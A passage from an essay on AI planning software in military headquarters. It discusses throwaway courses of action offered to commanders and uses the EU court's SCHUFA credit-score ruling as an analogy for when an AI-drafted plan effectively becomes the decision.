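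In the river example, COA 1 might be a throwaway. It puts the brigade on the far bank, where blowing the bridges would leave it no way back. The commander can reject it at once and give good reasons. A weak option like this helps the commander sound like the decider without giving them any more choice.

Software could make this habit better or worse. Planners have less reason to blame a lack of time when software can draft a full alternative in seconds. But a planner could also enter a favourite plan, ask for two others and get throwaways that read as well as serious plans. Neither Chersicla nor Brender measured how common the practice is among human staffs, so there is no rate to compare an AI with.

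Brender suggests that unchosen options, if they could have worked, can become backup plans or deceptions that the enemy will believe. The commander could therefore test the options by asking how the brigade would use COA 1 if COA 2 failed. If nobody has a sensible answer, the commander had fewer than three workable options.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

A European court has considered a company's argument that somebody else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The agency told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

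That argument mattered because Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. If the score was only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA could escape the rule. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

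The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as the decider, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling doesn't forbid scoring, because the regulation allows automated decisions in some circumstances, such as when a suitable national law authorises them.

The ruling is a useful analogy, though it doesn't govern military orders and a plan for holding a river is not a score about a person. The judges looked at what banks did with the score, and the bank's formal freedom to lend anyway didn't settle the matter. By the same reasoning, a commander's power to refuse a draft wouldn't rule out treating the draft as a decision. The judges also didn't have to find that the bank had made no decision. Likewise, an AI draft could determine where the battalions go while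 the commander decides whether to issue the order.

Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could count as a decision at a bank that relies on it alone but not at a bank that weighs it with other evidence, and that SCHUFA may have to inform people before it knows how a bank will use the score. Planning software raises the same difficulty, because one headquarters might sign whatever it recommends while another weighs its recommendations with other advice. Nobody could classify the software without looking at how each headquarters uses it.

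A headquarters would also struggle to show that its commanders draw strongly on drafts, because a brigade might issue only three orders in an exercise, whereas a bank handles many loan applications. A commander who accepted only 37% of the software's recommendations would still accept three in a row about one time in twenty. Even a long run of approvals would show only that the commander agreed with the drafts. The analogy also applies to drafts written by people, although Article 22 covers only automated processing. A commander who almost always signs what a trusted operations officer recommends draws just as strongly on that officer's drafts.
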